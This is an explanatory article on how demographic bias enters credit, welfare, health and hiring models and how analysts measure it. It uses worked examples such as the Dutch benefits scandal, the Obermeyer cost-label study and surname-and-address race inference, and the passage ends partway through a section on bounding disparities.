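# Detecting and correcting demographic bias in predictive and optimisation models

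## Predictive models, optimisation models and what counts as bias

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use statistical models when they decide who gets a loan, a treatment, an interview or an inspection. A predictive model is a rule, learned from past cases, that estimates an unknown outcome for a new case, such as whether a borrower will repay. An optimisation model picks the decisions that best serve a stated objective within stated limits, such as which patients get the 500 places on a care programme. Either can leave one race, gender or social class worse off than another, even when the model is given no information about these attributes. Statisticians, computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers study how to detect, interpret and correct such differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that most of their work concerns models that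 allocate benefits and burdens. Less of it concerns search engines, translation services and other tools that supply information.

### One loan applicant

Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, built a credit scorecard small enough to work through by hand. Their data cover 150,000 borrowers, with ten inputs for each, including age, monthly income, debts and past late payments. The data also record whether each borrower fell 90 days or more behind on a payment within two years. The recorded outcome that a model learns to predict is called its label.

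Training searches for the rule that best fits the labels. Chi and Birbil's procedure searched over whole-number weights from −10 to 10 for each input. It raised a rule's score for every future defaulter the rule flagged and lowered the score for every reliable borrower it flagged. The size of the penalty depends on how much risk the lender accepts. For a lender who refuses anyone with more than a 10% chance of default, the penalty for a mistaken flag is a ninth of the gain for a correct one. The resulting rule used five inputs, which did not include income.

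| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 52 or over | −2 |
| Share of available credit in use (0.6 means 60%) | 10 × the share |
| Eight or more open credit lines and loans | +1 |
| At least one real-estate loan | −1 |
| Any earlier late payment of 30 days or more | +9 |

For example, a 40-year-old applicant who uses 60% of her available credit, has nine credit lines and no mortgage, and has never paid late scores 6 + 1 = 7 points. Scores of 9 or less correspond to an estimated risk of 2.8%, scores of 10 to 14 to 14.0%, and scores of 15 to 17 to 26.8%. A lender who tolerates a risk of up to 10% therefore sets the threshold at 10 points, and she passes. If she had once paid a bill a month late, she would score 16, and the lender would flag her as high-risk.

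The 2.8% is a group rate, meaning that about 28 of every 1,000 borrowers with scores as low as hers would fall seriously behind. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, warns against reading such a score as the probability for one individual.

People made choices at each stage, and the choice of label is the easiest to overlook. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) uses a definition of default based on European Banking Authority guidelines. The definition covers 90 days of arrears, bankruptcy, and any restructuring of a troubled loan that costs the lender at least 1% of the loan's present value. A borrower who renegotiated early and never fell 90 days behind could be a defaulter under this definition but a good customer in Chi and Birbil's data.

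Labels also exist only for people who got a loan. The loans that *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines include 53,367 that the American online lender LendingClub issued in 2012, of which 8,644 defaulted. LendingClub turned down another 337,277 applications that year, and nobody can observe whether those applicants would have repaid.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a lender scores 100 applicants and flags 30 of them, then lends to all 100 as an experiment to see who repays. The table below, which statisticians call a confusion matrix, uses invented figures.

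| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 64 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Five rates follow from it.

| Rate | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of everyone who defaulted | 20/100 = 20% |
| Selection rate | Share of everyone the model flagged | 30/100 = 30% |
| True positive rate | Share of defaulters the model flagged | 14/20 = 70% |
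| False positive rate | Share of reliable borrowers the model flagged | 16/80 = 20% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged people who in fact repaid | 16/30 = 53% |

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are both calculated from the same 16 wrongly flagged people, but with different denominators. The false positive rate divides by the number of reliable borrowers, each of whom has a one-in-five chance of being wrongly flagged. The false discovery rate divides by the number of people flagged, so a loan officer reviewing flagged files should expect more than half of them to be mistakes. Writers often confuse the two, so the denominator is always worth checking. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the "false positive rate" by dividing by the number of people flagged, which gives the false discovery rate as defined here.

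The meaning of "positive" also depends on the application. In default prediction it usually means the bad outcome, so a false positive is a good borrower who is refused a loan. In hiring it usually means the good outcome, so a qualified person who is rejected is a false negative. *Classification* calls this reversal a frequent source of confusion.

Overall accuracy is not very informative in a case like this. The model above is right about 78 people in 100, and a model that flagged nobody would be right about 80. Moving the threshold does not solve the problem either, because lowering it to catch the six missed defaulters will also flag some of the 64 reliable borrowers the model now clears. Fairness criteria compare these error rates between groups, and some of the criteria conflict when the groups' base rates differ.

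### From scores to allocations

A threshold treats each applicant separately, but when money or places are scarce, giving more to one applicant leaves less for the others. An optimisation model handles all applicants at once. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes its three parts as decision variables (what the decision-maker can set), an objective (what to maximise) and constraints (what the solution must respect).

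Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, formulated an optimisation model for a bank. The decision variables are the loan amounts dᵢ, one for each applicant i. No loan may exceed the amount requested, and the loans together may not exceed the bank's budget B. A predictive model supplies each applicant's probability of repayment pᵢ, and the applicant's expected benefit is pᵢ × dᵢ. This assumes that a loan is worth its full amount to someone who repays and nothing to someone who defaults. The objective can combine these benefits into a single number in many ways.

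A small example of the same form shows how much the result depends on the objective. Ann and Ben each ask to borrow $100 from a bank that has only $100 to lend. The predicted chance of repayment is 90% for Ann and 80% for Ben.

| Objective | Ann's loan | Ben's loan | Total expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total benefit | $100 | $0 | $90 |
| Largest sum of the logarithms of the benefits ("proportional fairness") | $50 | $50 | $85 |
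| Largest benefit for whoever is worse off | $47 | $53 | $85 |

Under the objective most businesses would choose, a ten-point difference in prediction leads the optimiser to allocate everything to the higher-scoring side and nothing to the other. If part of that difference is an error that disadvantages one group, the optimiser magnifies it.

Chen and Hooker tested their model on the German credit dataset, which labels 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks. Maximising total benefit gave older applicants a larger share of what they had asked for than applicants under 35 received. Proportional fairness narrowed the difference but made the allocation somewhat less efficient. The test used only 200 applicants at a time, and the loan requests were randomly generated.

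It also matters whether a modeller puts a value in the objective or in a constraint. A city can let private firms maximise profit from its buses subject to a minimum service for poor districts, or it can have an agency maximise access subject to a budget. Laufer and colleagues point out that these designs contain the same two values but can produce very different bus networks, because the best solution tends to lie exactly at the limit a constraint sets. For example, a developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats will usually build exactly that number.

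The two kinds of model overlap, since training is itself an optimisation in which the weights are the decision variables and the fit to the labels is the objective. They are also often used together, with predictions feeding an allocation, and fairness in one does not guarantee fairness in the other. Suppose an agency divides one unit of funding between two people. The model predicts that a full unit is worth 2 to the first person and 1 to the second, so a rule that equalises predicted benefit gives them one third and two thirds. If a full unit is really worth 1.5 to the second person, the true benefits are 0.67 and 1, and the first person benefits less. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (Wang and Chen, 2026) describes this overcompensation and also the opposite failure, in which an agency corrects the predictions but then maximises total benefit, so the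 money goes to the group with more high-benefit people.

In *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines*, Osei (2026) measured how much disparity remains between two groups after their average benefits are made equal according to a model's predictions. Osei used US census data and a trained income predictor, then checked the result against people's actual incomes. About a third of the original gap remained, 34.4% in California and 35.7% in Texas. In simulations, the average remaining gap did not shrink as the population grew, so collecting more cases of the same quality would not have fixed it.

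### Three senses of "bias"

People who argue about whether a model is biased often mean different things by "bias". In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) attribute part of the confusion to the word itself, which some writers use as a description and others as an accusation. They use an older, neutral meaning, deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, moral or legal, and these three senses are worth distinguishing.

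Statistical bias is a systematic gap between an estimate and the truth. A scorecard that estimates a group's default risk at 2.8% when 5% of the group defaults is biased in this sense, regardless of who benefits.

A disparity is a measured difference between groups, whatever its cause. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) uses "performance disparities" for differences in how well a model works for each group, to distinguish them from statistical error. It also examines whether the figures that summarise these disparities are biased estimates.

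Wrongful discrimination is a moral or legal judgement about a difference in treatment. Sangiuliano's Stanford Encyclopedia entry, *Discrimination*, starts from a generic definition in which an act discriminates against someone if it disadvantages them because of some trait they have. What this definition covers depends on whether "because" refers to motives or causes. If it refers to motives, only the people who build or use a model can discriminate, because a model has no motives. If it refers to causes, an employer who hires only people with a high-school diploma, where fewer Black than white people have one, can discriminate without thinking about race.

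In the German credit data, different senses of bias lead to different assessments of the same model. Averaged over five random splits of the data, Chen and Hooker's ordinary predictive model classed 70% of applicants under 35 as good risks, against 82% of older ones. This 12-point disparity is close to the difference in the labels, which class 65% of the younger applicants and 76% of the older ones as good risks. The model somewhat overestimated the share of good risks in both groups, by similar amounts, so this error explains little of the disparity. However, it rejected about 18% of the younger applicants who were good risks, compared with 9% of the older ones. Whether a bank that used the model would wrong its younger customers depends on facts outside the data, such as why the labels differ and whether the bank could have done better.

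Terminology varies. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) uses "disparity" only for differences partly caused by an unjustified step. One of its examples is Duke Power, an American electricity company that required its workers to have diplomas. According to the paper, the company's bias about diplomas produced a racial disparity in hiring.

In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. For example, a lender might take points off every woman's score because she is a woman.

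Disparate impact means disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. The standard example is requiring a diploma for a job.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguishes between process and outcome, and observes that an outcome that looks unbiased can hide a biased process. A model may favour a group through one input and penalise it through another, so the effects cancel out in the totals even though individuals still face different rules.

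*Classification* lists race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth among the protected categories in the United States, but not socio-economic status. One reason is that the laws protecting these categories responded to campaigns against the exclusion of particular groups. Another is that income changes over a lifetime and lenders have an obvious reason to ask about it. In *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), the US Supreme Court declined to give wealth the same constitutional status as race.

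Yet income correlates with ancestry in the United States, and poverty and ill health worsen each other, so a model that sorts people by money also partly sorts them by race and health. Class can also matter in its own right. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) discusses the algorithm that set British school-leavers' grades in 2020, which marked down pupils at state schools. Neither class nor type of school is a protected characteristic under Britain's Equality Act.

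### The order of the work

Four parties share the job of finding and correcting bias. The developer builds the model. An internal validator, who works for the same organisation but did not build the model, looks for its faults. An outside auditor repeats the checks independently, often without access to the model's inner workings. The regulator sets the rules and can demand evidence. The division below is typical, though in a small organisation one person may be both developer and validator.

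| Step | Who mainly does it |
|---|---|
| Find where bias can enter: label, sample, inputs, objective | Developer, then validator |
| Obtain data on race, gender and socio-economic status | Developer or validator, within legal limits |
| Choose a measure, then estimate the gap and its uncertainty | Validator; auditor repeats it |
| Judge whether the gap reflects discrimination | Validator and auditor |
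| Establish what the law requires and permits | The organisation's lawyers, from the regulator's rules |
| Correct the data, the model, the thresholds or the allocation | Developer |
| Check the corrected model in use | Validator continuously; auditor and regulator at intervals |

The legal step comes before the correction because some repairs, such as a separate threshold for each race, may themselves be disparate treatment.

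## Finding where bias enters a predictive model

The developer of a predictive model chooses its inputs, then its label, then the past cases it will learn from. Any of these choices can introduce bias, and a remedy for one rarely helps with another. For example, if a model adds risk points for being foreign, a perfect label won't fix that, just as deleting an input won't fix a model that predicts the wrong outcome.

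### A group attribute used as an input

From 2013 to 2019 the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits to check. Every month, before making payments, the office ran its draft decisions through the model, which scored each one for the risk of a mistake. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, and the office withheld payment until they had finished. One of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), applicants without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores as a result.

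Staff checked about 79,000 people in this way between 2014 and 2019. The figures below come from the *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which the Dutch state secretary for finance sent to parliament in April 2022.

| | Childcare: selected | Childcare: all claimants | Rent: selected | Rent: all claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% | 31% | 7% |
| Average yearly income (applicant's for childcare, household's for rent) | €14,948 | €38,485 | €8,971 | €16,036 |
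| Median years since the applicant's citizen number became active | 2 | 28 | 2 | 22 |

The childcare figures imply that a claimant without Dutch nationality was roughly six times as likely to face a check as a Dutch one. The citizenship input may not explain all of that difference, because the selected claimants were also much poorer and only 23% of them had a partner, compared with 86% of all childcare claimants. In its analysis, the government concluded that nobody could isolate the effect of any one input, because inputs could strengthen or weaken one another and their weights changed over the years. It added that most of the selected claimants would probably have ranked among the highest risks even if one of their characteristics had been different.

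Reading the list of inputs would have exposed the problem on the first day. A developer can measure its size by scoring every application twice, changing only the citizenship field, and counting how many cross the threshold. This is easy while the model is running but hard years later, because the old versions may be lost.

Outsiders took much longer to find out. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, received a tip in April 2017. That July, the tax authority told it in writing that nationality played no part in choosing whom to check. The director of the benefits office did not concede until April 2019 that the tax authority's answers had been wrong or incomplete. The regulator's report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory, and also unlawful because less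 intrusive data would have sufficed. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its handling of nationality data (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*).

The model was one part of a larger scandal. Nearly 35,000 parents were falsely accused of fraud over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Amnesty International does not attribute all of this harm to the model. The model influenced whom the office checked, but under the office's rules, a missing signature could lead to a demand to repay a large sum at once.

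### Inputs that stand in for a group

The last row of the table shows a second, less obvious way for bias to enter the model. The model used the time since an applicant's citizen number became active. According to the office's own data protection assessment, the purpose of this input was to find out how long someone had been in the Netherlands. Deleting only the citizenship field would have left in place a good substitute for it, which statisticians call a proxy.

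A proxy can look like an ordinary business variable. The American lender Earnest refinanced student loans using a scorecard whose inputs and weights its staff chose. A higher score meant a better interest rate. Until September 2017, one input was the Cohort Default Rate, a US government figure for the average loan default rate at each college. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points, which affected both approvals and loan terms. It does not give the size of the gap. Earnest denied the allegations but settled in July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025), agreeing to pay $2.5 million and to stop using the variable.

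Leaving race out of a model does not remove its influence, and a short regression shows why. Let y be an applicant's recorded risk of default, z the default rate at the applicant's college, and a the applicant's race (1 for Black, 0 for white). Without the constants,

y = βz + γa + e

a = δz + u

The first line describes how recorded default varies with college and race together. The second describes how far college predicts race, and e and u are the unexplained parts. If the developer deletes a, the regression can use only z. Substituting the second line into the first gives z a weight of β + γδ, so the weight on college now includes part of the association between race and default.

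As an invented example, suppose recorded default rises by 0.5 points for each extra point on the college's default rate (β = 0.5) and is 10 points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers from the same college (γ = 10). Suppose also that each extra point on the college's rate goes with a 3-point larger share of Black applicants (δ = 0.03). The model without race then gives the college's default rate a weight of 0.5 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.8. If a college's default rate is 10 points above average, the model adds 8 points of predicted risk for all its applicants, Black and white, and 3 of those points reflect the race of the people who study there.

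Even if γ were zero, so that race added no predictive information once the college was known, Black applicants would still score worse on average if they attended colleges with higher default rates. This simpler mechanism is the relevant one for Earnest's scorecard, because people chose its weights instead of estimating them by regression.

One useful check for proxies is to train a separate model to predict the group attribute from the inputs. If it does much better than chance, the inputs together reveal the attribute, even if no single one looks suspicious. Another is to compare the points that each input gives to each group, then remove the input and measure how much the gap in approvals changes. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleges that Earnest did no testing of this kind. The company required a written certificate that each new lending criterion complied with its fair-lending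 policy, but its compliance officer never received one.

Proxies for demographic traits are hard to remove by inspecting a model's inputs. According to the Pulitzer Center, Amsterdam left nationality and postcodes out of Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, but the first version still wrongly flagged applicants of non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those of Western nationality.

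### A label that measures the wrong thing

A model can have defensible inputs and predict its label accurately, and still be badly biased if the label is a poor substitute for the outcome that matters. The best-documented example comes from American health care, where hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because these programmes are expensive, hospitals use commercial models to choose the patients. Such models score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

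Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used of these models at a large teaching hospital. They had the model's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, a combination that outside researchers rarely get. Their sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

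The model did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the following year, and it treated Black and white patients about equally in doing so. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care in that following year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A validator who compared the scores only with the label, cost, would have passed the model.

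The bias appeared when the researchers compared the scores with illness. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure and worse anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients who are equally ill. With the number of chronic conditions held constant, the difference is $1,801 a year. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, time off work, distrust of doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

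The researchers estimated the effect on admissions by simulating a fairer list. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which isn't available to a model in advance, so it is a better guide to the size of the problem than to what a new model could achieve.

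A second experiment tested what a developer could do in practice. The researchers trained three new models, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| Label | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
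| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. But the model that predicted illness captured less of the total cost, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had drawn patients at random from within each band of scores at the same enrolment rates. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the company tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

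Comparing each group's scores with a second measure of the outcome, one that the developer did not use as the label, exposes this kind of fault. Similar faults are likely wherever the recorded data differ from what they are meant to measure. Police data, for instance, record the crimes that officers detect, and officers watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

### Past decisions used as labels

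Employers and lenders often have no good measure of the outcome they care about, but they have years of records of their own decisions. A model trained on these records will learn to reproduce the decisions, including any bias in them. Suppose recruiters hired 30% of qualified men and 20% of equally qualified women. A model that predicted the recruiters' decisions perfectly would reproduce the ten-percentage-point gap, and an accuracy test would count every unfair rejection as a correct prediction.

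Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the usual example. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) drew on accounts from five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The tool gave candidates one to five stars, and by 2015 the company had realised that its ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

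Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but it could not rule out that they still distinguished men from women in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

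The Amazon case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because Dastin gives no selection rates and does not state explicitly that the training label was whether Amazon had hired the person. If the models instead gave higher scores to any résumé that resembled earlier ones, the bias came from a mostly male sample, and relabelling the same résumés would not have removed it.

Earnest is a clearer example of the mechanism, though this is also an allegation. Until 2018, its loan officers could override the refinancing scorecard, with no written policy on when to do so and no regular record of their reasons. They could, for example, give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. In internal messages, staff discussed individual officers' biases, and some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, Earnest then designed the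 model for its new student loans, launched in 2019, at least partly to replicate those earlier decisions.

Before using old decisions as training labels, a developer can ask several reviewers to judge a sample of those cases again, with names and other signs of group membership removed. If the new judgements differ from the old ones more often for one group, the labels are suspect. A quick test for a finished model that rates résumés is to delete the word "women's" from a résumé and see whether the rating changes.

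### Unrepresentative or badly measured data

Even with a well-chosen label, a model misleads if the people in its training data differ from the people it will score. Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for breaking the rules. The model combined 315 inputs using 500 decision trees. Each tree is a short sequence of questions, and each corrects the errors of those before it. The city investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model after nearly two years of requests. It also obtained the training data, without the labels, after the city disclosed it by accident.

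The model had been trained on people the city had already investigated. The city had selected some at random, but others through anonymous tips or themed investigations, which could cover, for example, all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, deliberately or not, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients.

Overstating everyone's risk equally would have done little harm, because the city used the scores only to rank people. But the ranking can become biased when different groups enter the data by different routes. Lighthouse Reports gives a hypothetical example in which tips uncover more fraud than themed investigations do, and women more often come to the city's attention through tips. The model would then associate women with fraud even if they committed no more of it than men. If cases selected by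 the model are later used to train it, this error can reinforce itself.

The dataset included only 52 people under 27, when a representative dataset of its size would have included about 880. Yet age was by far the most important input, and being young raised the score. Even if those 52 people had been a random sample, an observed fraud rate of 50% among them would be compatible with a true rate between about 36% and 64%.

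Some inputs were also poor measurements, including caseworkers' subjective assessments and even comments on a person's physical appearance. One input recorded the language a person spoke, but many people had the code 0, which the city could not explain. These people were over-represented among the high scores. Caseworkers were less likely to write comments in fields such as "attitude" for people with weak Dutch. For one profile the journalists tested, a young migrant worker, the missing comments slightly raised the score.

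To find out how the model used this information, Lighthouse Reports ran it on copies of the dataset that differed in only one characteristic. The model flagged 2.2 times as many people when everyone had poor Dutch as when everyone had good Dutch. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was almost 0.02 higher when everyone was a woman than when everyone was a man. Simply comparing the actual women and men in the data would have understated this penalty, because other characteristics partly hid the effect of gender and reduced the difference to 0.01.

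Without the labels, the journalists could not calculate error rates for each group or tell whether the people with higher scores had broken the rules more often. By the city's own evaluation, the model found fraud only 50% more often than random selection would have.

Checking the sample would not have required access to the model. Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026), in *Bias in AI systems*, define a selection ratio, which divides a group's share of the training data by its share of the population. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. The ratio for Rotterdam's under-27s was about 0.06. The city's code included a script to test whether people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. The city suspended the model in 2021, after similar internal checks found bias that it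 could not eliminate.

An unrepresentative test set can also hide such a fault. Suppose a face recognition system makes errors on 30% of darker-skinned women and 1% of everyone else. If darker-skinned women make up 5% of the test photographs, the overall error rate is under 2.5%, so the system looks accurate. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru, drew attention to this problem. Ahmad and colleagues say it exposed major disparities in how well face recognition worked for darker-skinned women. In a 2020 study of speech recognition in five American metropolitan areas, Koenecke and colleagues similarly found that commercial systems got roughly twice as many words wrong for Black speakers as for white speakers. In both fields, the basic check is to report errors separately for each group, and for combinations such as gender and skin colour, with enough people in each to give a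 reliable figure.

### How the faults came to light

Outsiders exposed most of these faults, and several needed unusual access or legal powers. Lighthouse Reports approached dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam handed over its model.

| Domain | Case | Entry point | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Dutch childcare and rent benefits | Nationality as an input; age of citizen number as a proxy | A tip to the data protection authority, which inspected the benefits office's systems |
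| Credit | Earnest student loans | College default rate as a proxy; alleged copying of earlier decisions | An investigation by the Massachusetts Attorney General |
| Health | Selection for extra care | Cost as the label for illness | Obermeyer and colleagues compared scores with medical records |
| Hiring | Amazon's recruiting tool | Résumés from a mostly male applicant pool, possibly with past hiring decisions as labels | The company noticed it; people familiar with the project told a journalist |
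| Welfare | Rotterdam's fraud model | Unrepresentative training data and poor measurements, besides gender and language as inputs | Internal checks, then journalists who ran the model on altered copies of the data |
| Face recognition | *Gender Shades* | Performance that overall accuracy can hide | Researchers examined results for darker-skinned women |

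## Obtaining data on race, gender and socio-economic status

US mortgage lenders collect applicants' race, but lenders generally may not ask for it on credit cards, car loans or student loans (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*). Earnest therefore could not have checked its student loans for a racial gap from its application forms alone. Lenders may still invite applicants to state their race voluntarily if they use the answers only to check their own compliance (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018, *Fairness Under Unawareness*). American health insurers also lack data on race for most of their members, because collecting it is expensive and some people fear discrimination if they answer.

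### Asking, linking and inferring

Self-report is usually the best evidence of race and gender, since both depend partly on how people identify themselves. Its main weakness is missing answers. Suppose a lender approves 100 of its 200 Black applicants (50%) and 70% of its white applicants, a gap of 20 percentage points. It then asks all of them their race. Every white applicant replies, but only 80 of the approved Black applicants and 40 of the rejected ones do. Among those who replied, 67% of the Black applicants were approved, so the gap appears to be 3 points. Asking at the time of application avoids this problem, because no decision has been made yet.

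A second option is to link the organisation's records to a population register or another agency's files. Dutch officials could report the nationality and income of benefit claimants because the state already held both. Linkage can cover people who would ignore a survey, but few private firms have access to such registers, and the two files often lack a shared identifier such as a social security number. Links also fail more often for people who have recently moved or changed their name, and these people may be concentrated in one group.

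The remaining option is to infer group membership from data the organisation already has. Analysts usually infer gender from first names. This works poorly for names that both men and women use, and it cannot identify non-binary people. The standard method for inferring race in the United States uses a person's surname and address.

### Surname and address

Health researchers developed this method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), in the late 2000s. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, later used it to support a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers. A study of US tax audits also relied on inferred race.

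BISG combines two sets of census figures. One gives the racial make-up of the people with each surname, and the other shows how each racial group is spread across the country. Bayes's rule then gives

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The analyst calculates the product for each race and divides each product by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

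For example, suppose 30% of the people with an applicant's surname are Black and 70% are white. One in 5,000 of the country's Black residents lives in the applicant's area, compared with one in 20,000 of its white residents.

| | Share of people with the surname | Share of the group living in the area | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.3 | 0.0002 | 0.00006 | 0.63 |
| White | 0.7 | 0.00005 | 0.000035 | 0.37 |

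The surname alone suggests that the applicant is white, but adding the address suggests otherwise. The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname and area are unrelated. This assumption fails if, for instance, most Black families with a certain surname live in a few towns. The formula also treats the applicant as a typical resident of the area, although people who apply for a mortgage may differ from their neighbours.

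### How inferred race distorts a gap

An analyst can use a 0.63 probability that an applicant is Black in two ways. A thresholded estimator counts the applicant as Black if the probability exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.5, and drops anyone who doesn't reach it for any group. A weighted estimator counts the applicant as 0.63 of a Black person and 0.37 of a white one. Chen and colleagues showed that both can give the wrong gap between groups even when every probability is correct.

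In their example, a lender receives 100 applications from each of two neighbourhoods. The richer one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has the reverse. With a cut-off of 0.5, the analyst labels everyone in the richer neighbourhood A and everyone in the poorer one B. The first two policies below come from Chen and colleagues, and the third is the second with the groups' approval rates swapped. The gaps are A's approval rate minus B's, in percentage points.

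| Approval rates | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer area 100%, poorer area 0%, for both groups | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Richer area: A 70%, B 80%. Poorer area: A 20%, B 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Richer area: A 80%, B 70%. Poorer area: A 30%, B 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |

Under the first policy, thresholding mislabels the 30 successful B applicants as A and the 30 unsuccessful A applicants as B. These errors correlate with loan outcomes because neighbourhood affects both the guess about race and the chance of getting a loan.

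The weighted estimator in effect assigns both groups in a neighbourhood its average approval rate. It is therefore accurate if neighbours of different races are approved at the same rate, as they are under the first policy. Under the third policy, it understates the gap because it misses the unequal treatment of neighbours, which is often what an auditor most wants to find.

Chen and colleagues derived the size of this error. In a large dataset, the weighted estimate of group g's approval rate differs from the true rate by

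−E[Cov(membership of g, approval | area)] / P(g)

Under the third policy, the covariance between belonging to A and getting a loan is 0.021 in each neighbourhood, and A makes up half of all applicants. The estimate for A is therefore too low by 0.021/0.5 = 0.042, giving 60.8% instead of 65%. The estimate for B is too high by the same amount.

To test the estimators on real decisions, the researchers used about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 for which they knew the applicants' stated race. The public data omit surnames, so they inferred race only from the census tract, a small area used in the US census. Here, thresholding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them, but the second policy in the table shows that both estimates can be too high.

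A stricter cut-off increased thresholding's error. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 excluded 63% of applicants instead of 6.5%. The Black applicants who remained lived in heavily Black tracts, where Black applicants had lower approval rates than elsewhere. Chen and colleagues still advise against relying on a low cut-off, because its error was smaller only because two larger errors happened to offset each other.

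When a model makes the decisions, the analyst can do better by inferring race from all the inputs that the model uses. The weighted estimate of the gap in selection rates is then unbiased, because people with identical inputs get identical decisions. This requires a second dataset that records both those inputs and race. Estimates of the gaps in error rates may still be inaccurate, since people with identical inputs may differ by race in whether they repay.

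*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) applies another approach, *quantification*, which estimates each group's share of the approved applicants and of the rejected ones without trying to label individuals correctly.

### Giving a range instead of a number

Kallus and colleagues proved that proxies such as surname and address generally cannot determine the size of a disparity between groups, however large the dataset. For example, a lender's records link area to approval and the census links area to race, but neither links race to approval.

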